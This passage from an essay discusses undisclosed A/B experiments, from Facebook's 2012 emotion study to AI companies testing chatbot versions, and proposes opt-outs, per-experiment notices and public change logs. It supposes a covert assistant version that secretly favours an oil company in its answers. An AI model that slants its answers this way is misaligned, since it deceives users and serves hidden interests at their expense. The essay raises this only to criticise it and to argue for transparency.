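People have argued about undisclosed experiments since at least 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published a study of Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had hidden some of the emotional posts in the feeds of 689,003 people. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words.

The effect was tiny, but the main objection was that Facebook had deliberately tried to change people's moods without asking them. The researchers said that users had agreed by accepting Facebook's data-use policy. Forbes then reported that Facebook had added the word "research" to that policy four months after the experiment. The journal published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out. It also noted that Facebook, as a private company,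 didn't have to follow the federal rules for research on people.

The ethicist Michelle Meyer has defended such experiments. She argues that companies change their products all the time, and nobody asks for consent when an untested change goes to everyone. A test exposes fewer people to the change and shows whether it does harm. If ChatGPT has 500 million users, a harmful change reaches 10 million of them in a 2% test and all 500 million in an untested release.

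Meyer and colleagues (2019) studied why people object to A/B tests. In 16 studies, they asked 5,873 participants about policies such as printing a safety checklist on doctors' badges or hanging it on a hospital wall. Participants often thought it was fine to give everyone either policy, but inappropriate to assign the two at random and compare the results. More educated people were just as likely to respond this way, and the pattern held even when there was no reason to prefer one policy.

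Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) found, by contrast, that people disliked a corporate experiment about as much as they disliked its worst arm, and no more. The two results conflict on whether people dislike experimentation itself, but both are consistent with people objecting to an experiment that has a bad arm.

That seems like the right test for an AI company too. If the company could openly give either version to everyone, it does little wrong by assigning them at random, and requiring consent may just push it to make changes without testing them. The plan-mode experiment probably passes, although the programmers who paid for the tool had a fair complaint that they couldn't opt out. A version that secretly favours an oil company fails, and would fail just as badly if everyone got it. Meyer's defence also assumes that the company wants to learn whether a change is good for users,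 which OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o didn't measure.

### What disclosure would do to the cover

An opt-out would help the woman most directly. She could ask her question with experiments on and off, as Claude Code users already can. If the oil company's report appeared both times, no one could blame an experiment, as long as the switch turned off every experiment. But most people never change their settings, so a covert change could still reach nearly everyone else.

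A company that tells each user when she enters an experiment, and names the experiment, can't invent one afterwards to explain the answers she got. A general line in the terms, such as "we regularly test different versions", would instead give the company a true and permanent excuse for any difference she found. Specific notices would become tiresome at a company like Spotify, which starts about 10,000 experiments a year, or 27 a day. The company could limit them to experiments that change what the AI says.

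A *public change log* would inform users without interrupting them. Google Cloud already keeps one for its contracts, with dated entries as minor as the renaming of Looker Studio to Data Studio on April 22, 2026. A log of changes to a chatbot's instructions needn't be longer. It would have to list who gets each version, though, or readers could mistake a difference between versions for an update. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, seems to have made this mistake in June 2026, when it reported a "high severity" change to Google's terms, including the loss of a promise to use reasonable skill and care. Its "before" copy has the heading "Country version: Vietnam", its "after" copy has "United States", and both have the same effective date.

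A company could leave a covert change out of its log or describe it falsely, and outsiders would need hashes or an auditor with access to the experiment registry to catch that. But falsely claiming that the log is complete would put the company in a worse legal position than silence does now. It would have made a false statement to its users, and the FTC wouldn't need to show that a slanted answer injured anyone.
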